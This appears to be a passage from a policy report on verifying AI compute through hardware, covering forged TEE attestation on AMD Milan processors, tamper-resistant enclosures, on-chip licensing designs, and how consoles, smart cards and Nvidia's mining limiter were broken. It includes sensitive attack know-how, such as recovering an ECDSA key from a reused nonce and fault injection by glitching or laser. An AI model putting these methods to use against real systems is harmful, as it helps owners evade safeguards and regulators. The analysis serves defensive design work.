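The attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors requires no physical access, and it defeated a design meant to limit the damage from old firmware. Each processor contains a root seed, and it hashes that seed repeatedly to make a different attestation key for each firmware version. Newer versions get values from earlier in the chain:

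seed for version *n* − 1 = hash(seed for version *n*)

Since nobody can reverse the hash, an attacker who breaks version 5 cannot calculate the key for version 6. But in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed, which gave them the keys for every version, including ones AMD has not released.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage of this attack as an old problem that the company fixed in 2021. AMD gave Shen and Qin a similar reason for taking no action on the second stage. The fix helps owners keep intruders out if they update their firmware, but an owner who wants to forge reports can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and then claim to be running the latest version. Milan was the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, and Shen and Qin do not claim that their attack works on later ones.

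### The operator has the hardware

TEE vendors do not promise protection against an attacker who can open the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that the attack does not change its earlier position on what is out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports the same response from AMD. This position is reasonable for the cloud market. As Asad and colleagues explain, SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that the cloud company might tamper with the software it manages but not with the hardware it keeps. A cloud company that soldered interposers into its customers' servers would risk its whole business.

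Governance reverses that assumption because the company in Malaysia owns the server and may gain from a false report. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, comes closest to providing what a regulator would want to know about a training run, but its threat model explicitly excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs. A formal verification tool confirmed the protocol's security under that threat model. This result is valuable to a cloud customer, but it doesn't cover an owner who physically tampers with the hardware.

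Policy writers can easily miss this limit because descriptions of confidential computing are inconsistent about physical attacks. Asad and Grunseid write in the introduction to their benchmark that confidential computing keeps out "someone with physical access". Asad's primer on SEV-SNP, from the same company and the same month, excludes bus interposition and other invasive physical attacks from the threat model.

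A stolen key's usefulness depends on what the regulator checks. If the regulator accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the company can forge reports for its whole fleet with one stolen key. If the regulator keeps a list of the company's processors and demands a separate report from each, the company has to extract a key from every one of its 1,250 servers (10,000 GPUs at eight per server). It can reuse its extraction equipment, so most of the extra cost would be labour. A register of individual processors is therefore a cheap way to make cheating much more laborious, but not impossible.

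In either case, the company can leave the GPUs alone. They would keep sending accurate reports about their firmware, while forged reports from the processors misstated which program was running. Attacking a GPU directly looks harder because its main memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opened the package to probe it would have a high chance of destroying the chip. But Nvidia's threat model excludes this kind of attack too, so the difficulty is a side effect of the GPU's design, and Nvidia doesn't guarantee it.

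### Possible remedies

One remedy is to attest to the data centre as well as the machine. Rezabek and colleagues use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what software a server has started and signs the record. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and their protocol ties the TPM's record to the TEE's report so that an attacker cannot combine a TPM record from a secure data centre with a TEE report from a machine at home. They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. The method does not yet work on AMD's processors, which do not record enough about running software.

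This "proof of cloud" relies on the data centre's operator being a neutral third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by cheating. If the company under inspection runs the data centre, the certificate is no stronger evidence than the company's own claim. A regulator could issue the certificates instead, but only after checking that nobody can tamper with the servers, which requires inspectors and seals.

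Physical custody has to begin before the operator can reach the hardware. An inspector who opens a server may find an interposer, but once the operator has the key, it can remove the interposer and leave the server looking normal. Seals would therefore have to go on at the factory or on delivery, and the regulator would need to know that they stayed intact. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain projects that rely on TEEs now use a related method, releasing secrets only to listed processors that they know to be in secure places.

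Manufacturers can also revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and Nvidia's verifying program already checks for this. Revocation works only once someone other than the thief knows about the theft. Academic researchers publish their results, but a company that steals its own server's key will keep quiet and can use the key to forge reports, including false answers to location checks. If researchers show that a whole generation of processors is vulnerable, a regulator can refuse every report from that generation. The regulator would then no longer accept forged reports from those processors, but honest owners would have to buy new ones.

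Better hardware would help most. Memory encryption that produces a different result each time it encrypts the same data would defeat the eavesdropping attacks, but Chuang and colleagues say that using it for large memories still needs research. Vendors sometimes defend against attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against a physical attack that its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes as outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

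For now, TEEs are most useful where the hardware's operator is not the attacker. A developer protecting its own model weights, for instance, can rely on guards and locked racks to keep interposers out. Attestation also suits a regulator checking a start-up that rents GPUs from a large cloud company, because the start-up controls its virtual machine but cannot touch the hardware, and the cloud company has little reason to help it cheat. But the largest cloud companies also train their own models, and in those cases the regulator needs to check the same company that controls the hardware.

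## How can a chip be built to resist its own owner?

A regulator can't guard every AI chip in person, so the protection against its owner has to be part of the hardware. Engineers have built sealed housings for cryptographic processors for decades, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which a sealed housing would have to let out, and its owner expects to be able to repair the server around it.

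### Physical defences and how they fail

A sensor mesh is a pattern of fine conducting lines in the walls of an enclosure. A circuit inside continuously measures their resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts a line. The mesh may miss a probe threaded between the lines, and it can't detect attacks that leave the walls intact. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest adding sensors for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. Cooling complicates the design because air or liquid has to pass through the wall. They suggest filling air vents with metallised foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. The radio-sensing prototype they cite had been tested only against metal probes.

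A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that trigger a mechanism to erase the chip's keys or ruin the chip. Erasing the keys is easier. Petrie and Aarne consider ruining the chip by discharging a large capacitor into it, permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses, or igniting a reactive layer on its surface. The enclosure fails if the attacker gets through before the response finishes or if the mechanism has no power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest nested batteries, so that removing an outer one triggers a response powered by an inner one. False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure raised one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 10,000 would still have about two a week, and each might interrupt training or destroy a working chip.

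Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, with the top grade under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't say what the cost per device would be, which matters most for a rule covering thousands of chips.

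A seal only records an intrusion, so it has no effect until somebody inspects it, but it needs no battery and doesn't ruin chips. An attacker can defeat a seal by copying it or by finding another way in, and some Cold War seals were apparently beatable. Petrie and Aarne expect that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips, under camera surveillance, would be difficult to hide.

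Another defence is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which measures small manufacturing differences that no factory can control and converts them into a key. The common kind measures memory cells and protects only the key. An enclosure PUF measures the conductors in the enclosure's walls, so a hole in a wall changes the key and the chip can no longer decrypt its own data. This works without a battery. However, deriving the key may take seconds, while the chip must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the same circuit therefore switches to active monitoring once the chip is running. An attacker might also read the key from the chip's wiring while the chip is using it. If the key protects only firmware that is identical on every chip, one leaked copy could unlock every chip.

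Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware, but only once the new version is on the chip. An owner who wants to keep a flaw in the current version can decline the update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes blocking any chip that has not installed an update within a set period, such as three months. An attacker might still load forged firmware by injecting a fault while the chip checks the signature. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

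None of these defences helps if someone added a hidden circuit before the enclosure was closed. Inspectors can take random chips apart, image them and compare them with a published design. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can check only a sample and can miss a change made to a few. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features and extra layers of metal make a chip harder both to attack and to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits are configured after manufacture and whose regular structure may be easier to examine. They also suggest using three processors from different makers and accepting the output that at least two agree on.

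### Three designs

Researchers have proposed three main ways to combine these defences into a working mechanism.

| | Counters already on the chip | Guarantee processor in an enclosure (FlexHEG) | Embedded authorization blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Keys fused into the chip, and the maker's signed firmware | The guarantee processor and its private key | A public key wired into each block; the authorizer holds the private key |
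| Point of failure | Firmware that can reset or misreport the counters | One enclosure, or one bug in the processor inside it | The authorizer's key, or a flaw that all blocks share |
| What must be redesigned | Counters and their storage | Server boards, cooling and repair; possibly the chip | The layout of the AI chip itself |

#### Counters and offline licensing

Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Offline licensing could use those counts to limit how much an owner computes. The licensing authority signs a file that allows a chip a certain amount of work, and the chip subtracts from that allowance as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. One RAND scheme would cut the chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the Malaysian example, a licence for 10^21 operations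 would last about 29 days. The chip needs no permanent connection, because the owner can deliver the file by any route. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of its processors.

O'Gara and colleagues consider the obvious ways an owner could cheat. The authority's signature stops the owner from forging licences, a serial number stops them from using one twice, and a device number ties each licence to one chip. A clock that the owner can't alter would stop them from stockpiling licences before breaking an agreement.

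The meter is the weak part because manufacturers included these counters for debugging, and users can reset them. A secure meter would have to count only up and keep its value through a power cut. Flash memory can store the value but wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save if the electricity fails. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest of the three designs and the weakest against a determined owner. He would use them for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve enclosed processors for international verification.

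#### FlexHEG

In FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the guarantee processor is a small computer with a public design. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for robust guarantees, all data and instructions enter the AI chip through this processor, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's internal workings as much. The guarantee processor also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and exchanges keys with its counterparts on other chips, which lets it determine how the cluster is connected. It can sign a statement such as "this model used less than 10^26 operations" without disclosing the model.

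Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 per cent. This favours keeping the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic would not need encrypting.

Choosing the size of the enclosure is harder. A box around a whole rack can follow standard dimensions, so engineers could build it sooner. But chips fail, and nobody should open the box to replace them, so the box would need to contain spares. A thief or a cheating owner who opened it would also reach every chip inside.

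A quicker route is to replace the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already swap this part for another manufacturer's, so this approach might not require a new AI chip. However, the replacement would directly observe only the traffic passing through it. It could also read the AI chip's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings. They mention an existing prototype that monitors power use, but it is far from the full design.

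#### Embedded authorization blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the protection across the chip. Thousands of small blocks each perform some essential task, such as addition or routing data, and each needs its own permission to continue:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce.
2. The owner forwards the nonce to the authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of states.
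3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against its built-in public key and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its task.

Nobody has to send the chip an "off" signal, so the owner gains nothing by shielding it from the network. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, which removes the usual reason for probing a chip.

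The authorizer, rather than the chip, holds the private key. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that carries the matching public key, and no update could replace that public key because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate in signing and using different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of a private key would be as serious as theft, because the chips that depend on it would stop working permanently.

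The blocks also do less than a guarantee processor. They control whether a chip may run but don't report what it computed. Petrie leaves workload-specific permission and a tamper-resistant log to future work.

### What half a per cent of a chip can buy

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, and that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. The arithmetic is correct:

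10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

(4 × 10^8) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Petrie presents this figure as a share of the chip's area, but it is a share of the transistors. The two are equal only if the blocks have the same transistor density as the rest of the chip. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would barely be enough once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side channels. The concern about glitches is sound, but the concern about side channels is weaker for Petrie's main design, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secrets that could leak. It does apply fully to the variants that store secret keys. Even if hardening tripled the size of every block, the blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

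The blocks are probably affordable, but their security depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a voltage glitch defeats any one block nine times out of ten. If the blocks fail independently, the chance of defeating all 10,000 at once is 0.9^10,000, which is effectively zero. But if one pulse on a shared power line upsets them all in the same way, the chance is nine in ten. A mistake in the signature-checking circuit would be worse, because all 10,000 copies would share it.

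Petrie proposes making the blocks differ from one another. They would run their checks at random moments, and some would use different algorithms or no cryptography at all. One variant stores 10,000 secret bits and requests 50 of them each time. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of monthly licences would still need about a year of guessing to forge one. These measures should make it less likely that the blocks all fail in the same way, but testing this requires attacking a real chip.

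We also can't tell from the number of blocks how many an attacker must defeat. Petrie writes in one passage that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that an attacker must defeat the majority. The answer depends on whether a program can avoid the parts of the chip that the blocks control, which only an audit of the finished layout would show.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The currently deployable mechanisms include cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. Using software to check a chip's location is near-term. Secure on-chip metering, FlexHEG and embedded off-switches all require research and development. A scheme in which several states must jointly approve a training run is speculative.

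Ansari then compared these ratings with the needs of four kinds of governance and found that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of mechanisms inside the chip, but Ansari also rates physical inspection and power monitoring as strong fits for a treaty, and both are available now. A treaty that relies on inspectors would therefore depend less on immature technology than one that relies on mechanisms inside the chip.

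The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some of the evidence is out of date. Ansari rates trusted execution environments lower partly because Nvidia's version did not support several GPUs working together, but the benchmark by Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight GPUs. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either of the two newer designs, FlexHEG and the embedded blocks, or tested them against physical attack.

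The usual timetable comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip mechanisms secure enough. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, its secure chips would therefore be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. Such designs can be imposed only because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

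Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by adding together the time to change the leading designs and the time for new chips to replace old ones. Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so the estimates are not independent. Both assume that manufacturers are actively working on the problem.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

A regulator might prefer to start with seals, since they are simpler than self-destructing enclosures. CNAS suggests tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

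The argument works well when the owner has to alter many chips. Suppose the company in Malaysia opens 500 of its 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 60 at random. The chance that the inspector finds none of the altered chips is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. If the inspector recognises only half of the tampered seals, that chance rises to about 22 per cent, and doubling the sample to 120 brings it back to about 5 per cent.

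Tamper evidence works badly against an attack that can be developed on one chip and reused on others. A company with 10,000 chips could open one, report it as faulty, and use any flaw or shared secret it found to attack the other 9,999 without touching their seals. Glitches delivered through the power supply may also leave no mark. Tamper evidence is therefore adequate only if each chip has its own keys and the design has no flaw that an owner can exploit from outside the enclosure.

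The frequency of inspections matters too. The company's cluster would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If inspectors come once a year, the company could open its chips the day after a visit and finish the run before the next one. Quarterly visits would interrupt the run early. For a limit of 10^25 operations, which the cluster could reach in 29 days, even quarterly visits might come too late. An inspector who then found broken seals would know that the chips' records were unreliable, but not what the chips had computed.

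Some seals will also break by accident. If repairs and rough handling broke 1 per cent of seals a year, inspectors at a data centre with 10,000 seals would have 100 broken ones to explain even if nobody had tampered with a chip, and a company that had opened 20 chips could blame the technicians. The regulator needs to know the normal rate of damage and decide in advance how many broken seals count as a violation.

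Finally, discovering a violation has to lead to a response, and a state that expels the inspectors can keep running its chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a partial remedy, renewing the chips' licences only after auditors receive evidence of compliance. The chips would then stop working some weeks after the inspectors left, unless the state broke the licensing mechanism first. With the inspectors gone, it would have no reason to hide the attempt.

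## What does the hacking of consoles, copy protection and smart cards show?

FlexHEG and the embedded blocks have not been built yet, so their nearest precedents are products whose makers tried to control hardware after selling it. Console makers wanted their machines to run only approved games, broadcasters wanted smart cards to decode only the channels a customer had paid for, and Nvidia wanted some of its graphics cards to be bad at mining cryptocurrency. The attacker owned the device, could work on it in private and could buy another if it broke.

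Rohlf (2024) considers hardware-enabled mechanisms very similar in concept to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games. He argues that the mechanisms would have no lasting value if someone found a reusable way to break them. Most of the protections described below were broken in such a way.

### One secret for every console

Microsoft launched the original Xbox in November 2001. When the console started, its processor ran 512 bytes of code hidden inside another chip, and that code used a secret key to decrypt the next stage of the start-up software. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built a circuit board to record the data passing between the chips. The hidden code travelled unencrypted, so within a few months he had the code and the key. Every Xbox contained the same key, so anyone who knew it could write start-up software that all of them would accept.

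Microsoft changed the key in later consoles and added a check on the next stage of the start-up code, using a cipher called TEA as a hash function. Cryptographers already knew that TEA was unsuitable for this because different inputs can give the same result. Hackers found a way to change the code without changing its hash, so the new consoles accepted it.

The Nintendo Switch, launched in March 2017, had a much simpler flaw. Its processor, designed by Nvidia, has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB. One command includes a length, and the boot ROM (the permanent code that a chip runs first) didn't check whether that length was reasonable. An attacker could ask for too much data and overwrite the memory that determined what the processor ran next. Two groups of hobbyists published the flaw in April 2018. To exploit it, owners needed only a USB cable, a computer and a piece of wire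 to connect two contacts. Nintendo had sold more than 17 million consoles by then and could not change the boot ROM in any of them, so it could correct the flaw only in new ones.

### How the PlayStation 3 gave away its signing key

Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, ran only software that Sony had signed. The signature method, ECDSA, is sound and still widely used. Each signature needs a fresh secret random number, but Sony used the same number every time. The group fail0verflow announced this flaw in December 2010, after gaining enough access to the console to read the signatures.

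Call the private key *d*, the hash of the file *z* and the secret random number *k*. The signer uses *k* to calculate a public number *r*, then calculates

s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

and publishes *r* and *s* as the signature. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number, so division has a special meaning, but the algebra works in the usual way.) One signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*, which is not enough to find either.

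Now suppose the signer uses the same *k* for two files with hashes z₁ and z₂. The value of *r* is also the same, so anyone comparing the signatures can see the mistake. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *d*:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ k

k = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

The attacker puts *k* back into the first equation and solves for the private key:

d = (s₁ × k − z₁) ÷ r

For example, let d = 7, k = 5 and r = 2, and let the two hashes be 11 and 1. The signatures are s₁ = (11 + 14) ÷ 5 = 5 and s₂ = (1 + 14) ÷ 5 = 3. An attacker who sees only the hashes and signatures calculates k = (11 − 1) ÷ (5 − 3) = 5, and then d = (5 × 5 − 11) ÷ 2 = 7.

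Anyone with the real key could sign software that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's. Sony replaced keys in later updates and changed the hardware of later models, but a console whose owner refused the updates still accepted software signed with the old key.

The same mistake could ruin an offline licensing scheme. If a regulator licensed 10,000 chips every month, their owner would receive 120,000 signatures a year. If the regulator signed with ECDSA and used the same *k* for two different licences under one private key, the owner could calculate that key and sign its own licences without opening a chip. Signing software can avoid the problem by deriving *k* from the private key and the message instead of using a random number generator.

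The PlayStation 3's security held for four years, though perhaps not only because of its design. Until April 2010, Sony let owners install Linux, which gave many skilled hobbyists what they wanted. Sony then removed the feature, and fail0verflow argued that the removal prompted the serious attacks.

### Pay television and replaceable cards

Pay-television companies fought their customers for longer than any console maker. A subscriber's smart card held the keys that unscrambled the channels, and pirates sold altered or copied cards. Some viewers had no lawful alternative. Sky would not sell subscriptions in Germany, so people there used a program on a home computer in place of the card.

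In 1996, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn described one way to get the keys out of a smart card. The card sends a message to the decoder one byte at a time, counting down the bytes left to send. If an attacker disturbs the card's clock at the right moment, the card skips the instruction that ends the message and keeps sending whatever comes next in its memory, which may include its keys. Because a whole generation of cards shared secrets, attackers could reuse such a break on other cards.

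Unlike Nintendo, broadcasters could send commands to their cards and replace them cheaply. On 21 January 2001, the American company DirecTV broadcast a command that permanently disabled hacked cards, reportedly about 100,000 of them. According to the hackers, the company had prepared for this over months by sending small updates that seemed harmless. DirecTV also mailed new generations of cards to paying customers.

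A regulator could copy this by putting the security functions in a part that owners can swap, such as the replacement network controller discussed above. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an added part from the AI chip than one built into it. A television card avoids this problem because the picture stays scrambled without the keys it supplies. A swappable module would likewise have to supply something the chip needs to work.

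### Nvidia's limit on mining

The closest precedent for governing AI chips is a limiter that Nvidia built into the RTX 3060, a graphics card it launched in February 2021. The limiter was meant to detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve the card's speed on them, because Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer control the card) would stop users from removing the limit.

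About three weeks later, Nvidia released a test driver that contained code from internal development and switched the limiter off in some set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners kept copies. From May 2021, Nvidia sold revised cards that did not work with that driver. By August, one mining program could reach about 70 per cent of full speed on the revised cards, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that reached full speed.

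Miners earned money from every card they unlocked, and they needed no equipment beyond a computer. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from the manufacturer, Nvidia, and demanded that it remove the limiter. The group leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to sign malware.

The limiter was a commercial compromise, and Nvidia had less reason to perfect it than it would have under a treaty. But the case suggests two problems for any rule that depends on recognising a workload. The manufacturer has to protect its own development software as carefully as the chip, and users who profit from a forbidden workload will keep changing it until the chip no longer recognises it.

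### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in November 2013, shows how much a maker can improve a console's security. Hackers had broken its predecessor, the Xbox 360, in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller*. Updates closed almost all of those holes. The 2011 attack, which lasted longest, sent a very short pulse to the processor's reset pin, which made the processor carry out an instruction incorrectly.

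Microsoft assumed that some of the Xbox One's software would fail. According to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft signed and protected each layer separately and kept changing the keys, so that a hacker who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. This limited the damage from a software exploit published in 2024, which Microsoft fixed with an update. Microsoft could replace every critical piece of code except the security processor's boot ROM.

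In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on that boot ROM. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the defences he faced. The ROM had only about 19 KB of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. Microsoft had also disabled the debugging connections and added random delays to make it harder to time a fault.

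Gaasedelen built his own measuring equipment to follow the chip's start-up process through its power consumption and other outside signals. He then caused two brief drops in voltage. The first made the chip skip the code that sets up memory protection. The second disturbed the copying of data from the console's storage, so that the chip jumped to instructions he had placed there. He could then decrypt the later firmware and bypass the signature checks.

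Each drop in voltage worked about once in 100 tries, so both worked together about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took millions more tries. Microsoft cannot repair affected consoles, because the flaw is in the silicon. But Bliss works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. TechSpot reports speculation that someone might turn Bliss into a modchip, a small add-on circuit that carries out an attack automatically. It adds that the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited, because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One.

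Microsoft had also reduced the incentive to attack the Xbox One by letting owners, from 2016, switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs. As with Linux on the PlayStation 3, it's hard to tell how much of the console's long survival came from its defences and how much from a shortage of motivated attackers.

### The six cases compared

| System | Protection | Time to public defeat | Motive and equipment | Reusable? | Could the maker repair it? |
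|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | Hidden start-up code and a secret key | A few months | Curiosity; a home-made board to record data between chips | Yes, all consoles shared the key | Only in new consoles, and the first repair failed |
| PlayStation 3 | Signed software | Four years | Running Linux; a computer and earlier exploits | Yes | Partly, for owners who installed updates |
| Nintendo Switch | Secure boot | 13 months | Running home-made or pirated software; a USB cable and a wire | Yes | Only in new consoles |
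| Pay-television cards | Keys inside a smart card | Months to a few years per generation | Free viewing and pirate sales; card programmers and glitching devices | Often | Yes, by replacing cards |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Checks between chip, firmware and driver | About three weeks | Mining income; a downloaded driver | Yes | Partly, in revised cards that miners later unlocked |
| Xbox One | Layered software and a hardened boot ROM | 12 years | Research; custom measuring and glitching equipment | Partly, each console needs wiring and many attempts | Not in the original model |

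An AI chip's protection only needs to last while the chip is useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for this 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. A chip that resisted attack as long as the Xbox One would probably be obsolete before anyone broke it, but the Switch's protection and the mining limiter failed far too early.

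A tamper-proof enclosure would not have protected the PlayStation 3, the Switch or the mining limiter, because nobody had to cut into a chip to defeat them. The PlayStation 3 failed because of a repeated number, the Switch because of an unchecked length, and the mining limiter because of a driver released by mistake.

### A paid public test

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, random delays and detectors for voltage glitches. The company hid a secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to read it within a month. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that nobody did, and that four entries succeeded after the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

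Aedan Cullen attacked the chip through one of its own defences. At start-up the chip reads its security settings from memory, and between those reads it reads a known value to check that the power is steady. Cullen cut the power to the memory just after one of these checks. The chip then kept reading the known value instead of its settings, and that value, read as settings, happened to allow debugging.

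Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make Raspberry Pi's chip skip one instruction and run unsigned code. Raspberry Pi had hardened the part of the program that accepts a restart command, but the next part did not check that its input was safe. Muench spent several months on the attack and hit many dead ends.

Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the chip's package and fired a laser pulse at the silicon. The voltage detectors did not register the pulse, and the chip checked the signature on a genuine program but then ran his instead. He built the laser system himself, and Keysight treated it as an example of how cheap such equipment has become.

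The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to read the memory directly. Its method could not quite separate neighbouring bits, so it did not yet reveal a complete key. Raspberry Pi had also hired Hextree to test the chip. Hextree found that the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible and did not respond to electromagnetic pulses at all. The winners and Hextree's Thomas Roth later published the work together in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

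Raspberry Pi paid each of the four winners in full, for a total of $80,000. It learned that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults in a row and how much a laser attack cost. Designs for governance hardware depend on the same kinds of estimate, and the RP2350's designers had the finished chip available when they made theirs.

Raspberry Pi released a corrected version about a year after the launch. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that the new version blocks every attack from the contest except IOActive's, for which the company recommends storing secrets differently. Owners of the old version have no remedy for two of the attacks. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of that version, but it had already sold more than half a million boards in the product line that uses the chip.

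In September 2026 another team, Ledger Donjon, read the challenge secret with a laser, according to Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026). Hackaday doesn't mention which version of the chip the team attacked, so the repairs may not have failed. The team's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes using a laser against a security-certified chip in a cryptocurrency payment card.

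### States are not hobbyists, and data centres are not consoles

Rohlf argues that a state trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone has spent on jailbreaking an iPhone (removing Apple's restrictions on its software), and he advises designers to assume that it will find any flaw they leave. A state could also try to steal the source code or break into the engineers' computers. Sony sued a PlayStation 3 hacker, and an American court sent a seller of Switch modchips to prison, but a state has little to fear from the courts.

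States also benefit from the falling price of attacks. Tom's Hardware describes a Scottish hobbyist who gave up on modifying an Xbox 360 in 2017, partly because he lacked the right programming tools. In 2026 he finished the job using the glitching circuit he had bought in 2017 and a $4 board that did the programming.

In other ways, a data centre operator has a harder task than a hobbyist. A hobbyist succeeds by getting one console to work, even after destroying ten others, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for months. Suppose an AI chip had a flaw like the one behind Bliss, and both glitches succeeded together once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt a second, a chip would take just under three hours to break on average. At one a minute, it would take about a week. The operator might have to repeat this after every restart, and each chip would need its own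 glitching circuit.

These delays would not stop a patient operator, because it could attack all its chips at once. The wiring is a bigger obstacle, but hackers have repeatedly turned difficult physical attacks into products. After Nintendo corrected the flaw in the Switch, sellers offered a modchip that disturbed the processor's voltage instead, and hobbyists later made their own version with a one-dollar microcontroller. If fitting such a device took an hour, one technician would need about five years to modify 10,000 chips, and 60 technicians would need about a month. A state could easily afford that. A company that wanted to escape notice would have to trust all 60 technicians and hide 10,000 added circuits from inspectors.

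Cheating in secret also makes it harder to get help. Console hackers worked in public, shared tools and built on one another's discoveries. A company under inspection can read what such hackers publish, but it cannot ask strangers to help it break its licences. It also needs new drivers, repairs and spare parts, which the manufacturer can refuse to supply if it suspects cheating. These constraints matter less to a state that has openly left an agreement, or to a smuggler who never had the manufacturer's support.

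AI chips also sell for enough to allow more expensive protection than consoles had. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a 5 per cent increase in cost if regulation required it. On a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500, about three times the launch price of an Xbox One. None of the consoles had an enclosure that erased its keys when opened, so their history doesn't show how well that defence works.

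### Breaks that nobody reports

These six cases are famous mainly because hackers won. Products that nobody broke, or that nobody tried to break, rarely make the news, so we can't use the table to estimate what proportion of such protections fail. Rohlf himself mentions a counterexample, the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones, which has largely withstood attack in recent years.

The record also leaves out breaks that the attackers kept secret. Hobbyists announce their successes, but an intelligence agency that found a flaw in a chip would have good reason to keep it secret. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long each protection lasted.

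Public contests correct part of this bias because they also record failed attempts. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical way to recover the RP2350's encryption key from the chip's power use. Almost six months later nobody had won, so the company switched off one of the chip's defences to make the task easier, and it later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The lack of a winner in those first months is some evidence for the design, but $20,000 would pay a skilled team for only a few weeks.

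## Can signal delay prove where a chip is?

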